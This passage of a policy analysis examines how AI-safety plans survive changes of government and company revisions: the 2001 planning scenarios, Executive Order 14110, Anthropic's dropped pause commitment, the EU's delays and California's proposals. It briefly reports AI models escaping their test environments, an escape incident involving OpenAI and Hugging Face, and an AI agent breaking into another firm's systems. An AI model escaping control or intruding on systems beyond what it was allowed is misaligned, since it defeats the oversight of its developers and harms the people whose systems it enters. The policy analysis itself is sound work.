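The terrorism-heavy capability list that Mengesha and colleagues criticise came from the National Planning Scenarios, which US officials wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios were terrorist attacks, including ones with a nuclear bomb, anthrax and contaminated food. The other three were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane.

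Suppose 12 of 15 planning scenarios involve terrorism. If planners rank capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help, a capability useful only against terrorists scores 80%, while one useful only in the other three scenarios scores 20%, however likely hurricanes are. Doubling the number of non-terrorism scenarios to six would raise the second score only to 33%.

Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,300 people in August 2005, but the 2007 edition of the capability list still relied on the same 15 scenarios. The government replaced the list only in 2011, after a new national risk assessment. The scenarios' age was only part of the problem, because the set was unbalanced from the start. It did include hurricanes, and in 2004 officials had rehearsed a fictional one hitting New Orleans, so up-to-date scenarios would not have been enough without people who acted on them.

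AI scenarios can go out of date in a couple of years. The escape scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 assumed that the warning would come from a developer's employees, but in the OpenAI incident of 2026 the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. A government that had planned only for warnings from employees might have had no procedure for a call from a victim.

To check whether their scenarios still fit, Mengesha and colleagues compared them with the UK government's five possible worlds of 2030 and found that each scenario could happen in at least two. Most fit the "Take-off" world better than "Slow Burn", so a list of capabilities based on them would be skewed if AI progress turned out to be slow. A government could repeat the comparison whenever it updates its picture of the future, drop scenarios that no longer fit any world, and write new ones for neglected worlds.

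Adding a newly prominent threat to a plan may not help much, because in the pilot the capabilities needed differed about as much between two scenarios of the same threat class as between classes. For example, whether an AI acts alone may matter as much as whether the danger is digital or biological. The summer's incidents suggest it is also worth distinguishing models on sale from models that a developer is still testing. After every serious incident, reviewers could check whether any scenario in the plan resembled it, and rewrite the scenarios if several incidents in a row resembled none of them.

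### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies well over 100 tasks, many with deadlines counted in days. Four of them show the range:

| Deadline | Agency | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Commerce Department | Make developers report large training runs and safety test results | It began requiring reports, and proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never finished it |
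| 150 days | Office of Management and Budget | Tell agencies how to manage their own use of AI | It issued the guidance on 28 March 2024, exactly on time |
| 180 days | White House science office | Write a framework for screening DNA orders | It published the framework in April 2024 |
| 270 days | NIST | Write guidelines on the risks of generative AI | It published them in July 2024 |

The order's implementation record was good. The White House reported that agencies had met their deadlines at 90, 180 and 270 days. Congress's auditors checked 13 management and staffing requirements due by March 2024 and found that agencies had met them all. Agencies have completed far fewer of the recommendations in the 2025 AI Action Plan, though the counts aren't strictly comparable and most of those recommendations had no deadline.

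The order also had some parts of a living plan. The 10^26 threshold was a trigger for companies to report, and the Commerce Department was supposed to update it regularly. But the order did not require any specific government action if a company reported that its model could help make a weapon.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, 448 days after Biden had signed it. The Republican Party had promised to do this in its July 2024 platform. On 23 January, Trump signed another order directing officials to review everything done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

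Much of the work done under the order survived. The new administration replaced the guidance on agencies' own use of AI but kept their chief AI officers. NIST's guidelines remained available, and the DNA framework still applied to federally funded scientists. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which it had set up to help carry out the order, as CAISI and gave it more emphasis on competitiveness and national security. But developers no longer had to report their training runs, because that duty depended on the order.

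Work that had produced an office, a job or a published standard was harder to undo than a duty that rested only on a president's signature. Deadlines helped, since agencies had finished much of the work before the election. A government that expects to lose power can improve its plan's chances by hiring people and signing contracts before it writes strategy documents.

A statute gives stronger protection. The UK's 2008 Climate Change Act has outlasted governments of both main parties. But passing a law requires a majority in the legislature, which Biden did not have for AI, and a later majority can repeal it.

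A new government should have 90 days to say publicly whether it will keep, change or drop each trigger, and the old triggers should apply until it does. Ministers could still abandon the plan, as they must be able to in a democracy, but they would have to do so openly. The institute that runs the tests would then know which results still mattered.

### The UK's change of government in 2026

The British case was a milder test because the governing party stayed in office and Narayan kept handling AI. The AI Security Institute and the work on incident reporting continued after DSIT was abolished.

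Responsibility was preserved less well, because the cyber plan had made a DSIT official responsible for shared technology risks. The plan's first milestones are due in March 2027. If nobody is accountable for them by then, that part of the plan will have lapsed without any minister deciding to cancel it.

It is not yet known how a change of governing party would affect AI safety work in Britain. The British institute has staff and a budget, like the American one, so it would probably survive in some form. A new government could change what the institute tests much more easily than close it, and some triggers might then lack the measurements they depend on.

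### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included an if-then commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as a promise to pause the development and deployment of Anthropic's models if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

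In its place, the company separated the steps it will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended.
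- Governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness and growth first. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly didn't happen.
- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

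Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was a factor, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic had made safety its selling point, so if it could not keep such a promise, they saw little reason to expect other companies to.

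The critics are right about the most important change, which was dropping the commitment to pause. A promise to pause is valuable because it holds even when pausing would hurt the company, and competition was already an obvious risk in 2023. Anthropic's first reason for the change supports caution at least as well as it supports dropping the commitment. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company could treat it as crossed, as it did for biological weapons in May 2025.

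Anthropic's third reason is stronger. A promise to meet a standard that no company can meet amounts to a promise to stop, and staff and investors might never have let it take effect. Anthropic considered quietly defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach, but decided to announce the change openly. It had also kept the part of the policy that it could manage, by introducing filters against chemical and biological misuse.

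Later events don't clearly favour either side. Nesov mentions that Anthropic has delayed a large training run until January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the delay among the company's voluntary actions to slow frontier AI development. This suggests that a company can still hold back without a binding promise, though outsiders can't count on it to do so.

The treatment of cyberattacks is a smaller but more worrying example. Anterola and colleagues record that the previous version of the policy said sophisticated attacks "could pose serious risks", but that the right threshold and safeguards were still unclear. Version 3.0 dropped the category instead of setting them, shortly before Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on AISI's simulated company network. A plan that leaves an entry blank needs a cautious default that applies if nobody fills it in on time.

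Frequent revision makes it harder to notice when a plan has been weakened. Anthropic lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its safety policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, whereas the first major revision took more than a year. A living plan is supposed to change often, so readers need to know which changes weaken it. One solution is to let tighter triggers take effect at once, but looser ones only after six months and a published reason. A looser trigger would never apply to a model that had already reached the old one.

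### Whether governments face the same pressure

The EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, shortly before they were due to take effect. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) notes that its supporters talked about "burden reduction" and protecting Europe's competitiveness. The law is now expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

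Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much, and complains that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and gained time without fixing the underlying problems. A delay can therefore disappoint people who want stricter rules as well as people who want simpler ones.

The EU held firm in some areas. The Commission's power to demand access to the most capable models took effect on 2 August as planned. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance.

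California is moving in the opposite direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from 18 November, which followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are still proposals, but California is making them even though it may have more to lose than any other state if AI companies move away.

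Foreign competition pushes governments to loosen their rules, and visible incidents push them to tighten them. The strength of the competitive pressure depends on the assigned action. If Britain orders its DNA suppliers to screen customers or helps its hospitals work without computers, no rival gains much. If it orders a domestic developer to stop training a model, a foreign competitor may get ahead, and the developer will tell ministers so. Governments can expect their defensive commitments to last longer than their promises to restrict development.

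For the second kind, writing the exception in advance is better than letting ministers invent one under pressure. The plan might allow a minister to lift a restriction if an independent body certifies that a foreign developer has trained a comparable model without similar safeguards. The exception should expire after 90 days unless the body renews it. A vague reference to "competitiveness" would let the minister lift the restriction at any time.

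### Reporting burdens, staff and secrecy

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that AI rules differ in which models they cover and how quickly developers must report incidents. A company whose AI agent breaks into another firm's systems might have to write separate reports for New York, California and the EU, each of which defines the incident differently.

The cost of duplicate reporting is easy to exaggerate for large developers. If a company has 50 reportable incidents a year and spends 40 hours on each of three reports per incident, the work takes 6,000 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford that, but it could ruin a start-up with ten employees. Governments could remove much of the duplication without losing any information by accepting one shared form, filed by the earliest deadline.

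Staff shortages are a more serious obstacle. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR needed 11 weeks to examine one question at one company. If a thorough examination took six people 11 weeks, 36 people working without holidays or other duties could complete about 28 a year. Kumar and Manning's lowest forecast is 103 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

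Lowering a compute threshold to catch efficient models would add to the unit's workload. The unit would have to choose which models to examine closely, and quick automated tests could help. A plan should also state how many trained staff each trigger requires, because a minister who sees an unfilled post must either fund it or admit that the trigger may not work.

Secrecy makes all these problems harder to notice. METR responded to Anthropic's redactions by publishing a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing. Even with access to the evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it, so a government that received all of it would still need experts to assess it.

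Kaplan's disclosure is a simpler case because it concerned only a number. Companies could have told regulators in confidence how much compute each leading model used, including models below the threshold, and officials would have seen months earlier that the threshold was losing its meaning. Somebody also has to check those figures. California's failed SB 1047 would have placed duties on both developers and the companies that provide computing power. A similar duty could let a regulator compare a developer's figure with the cloud company's records without publishing either.
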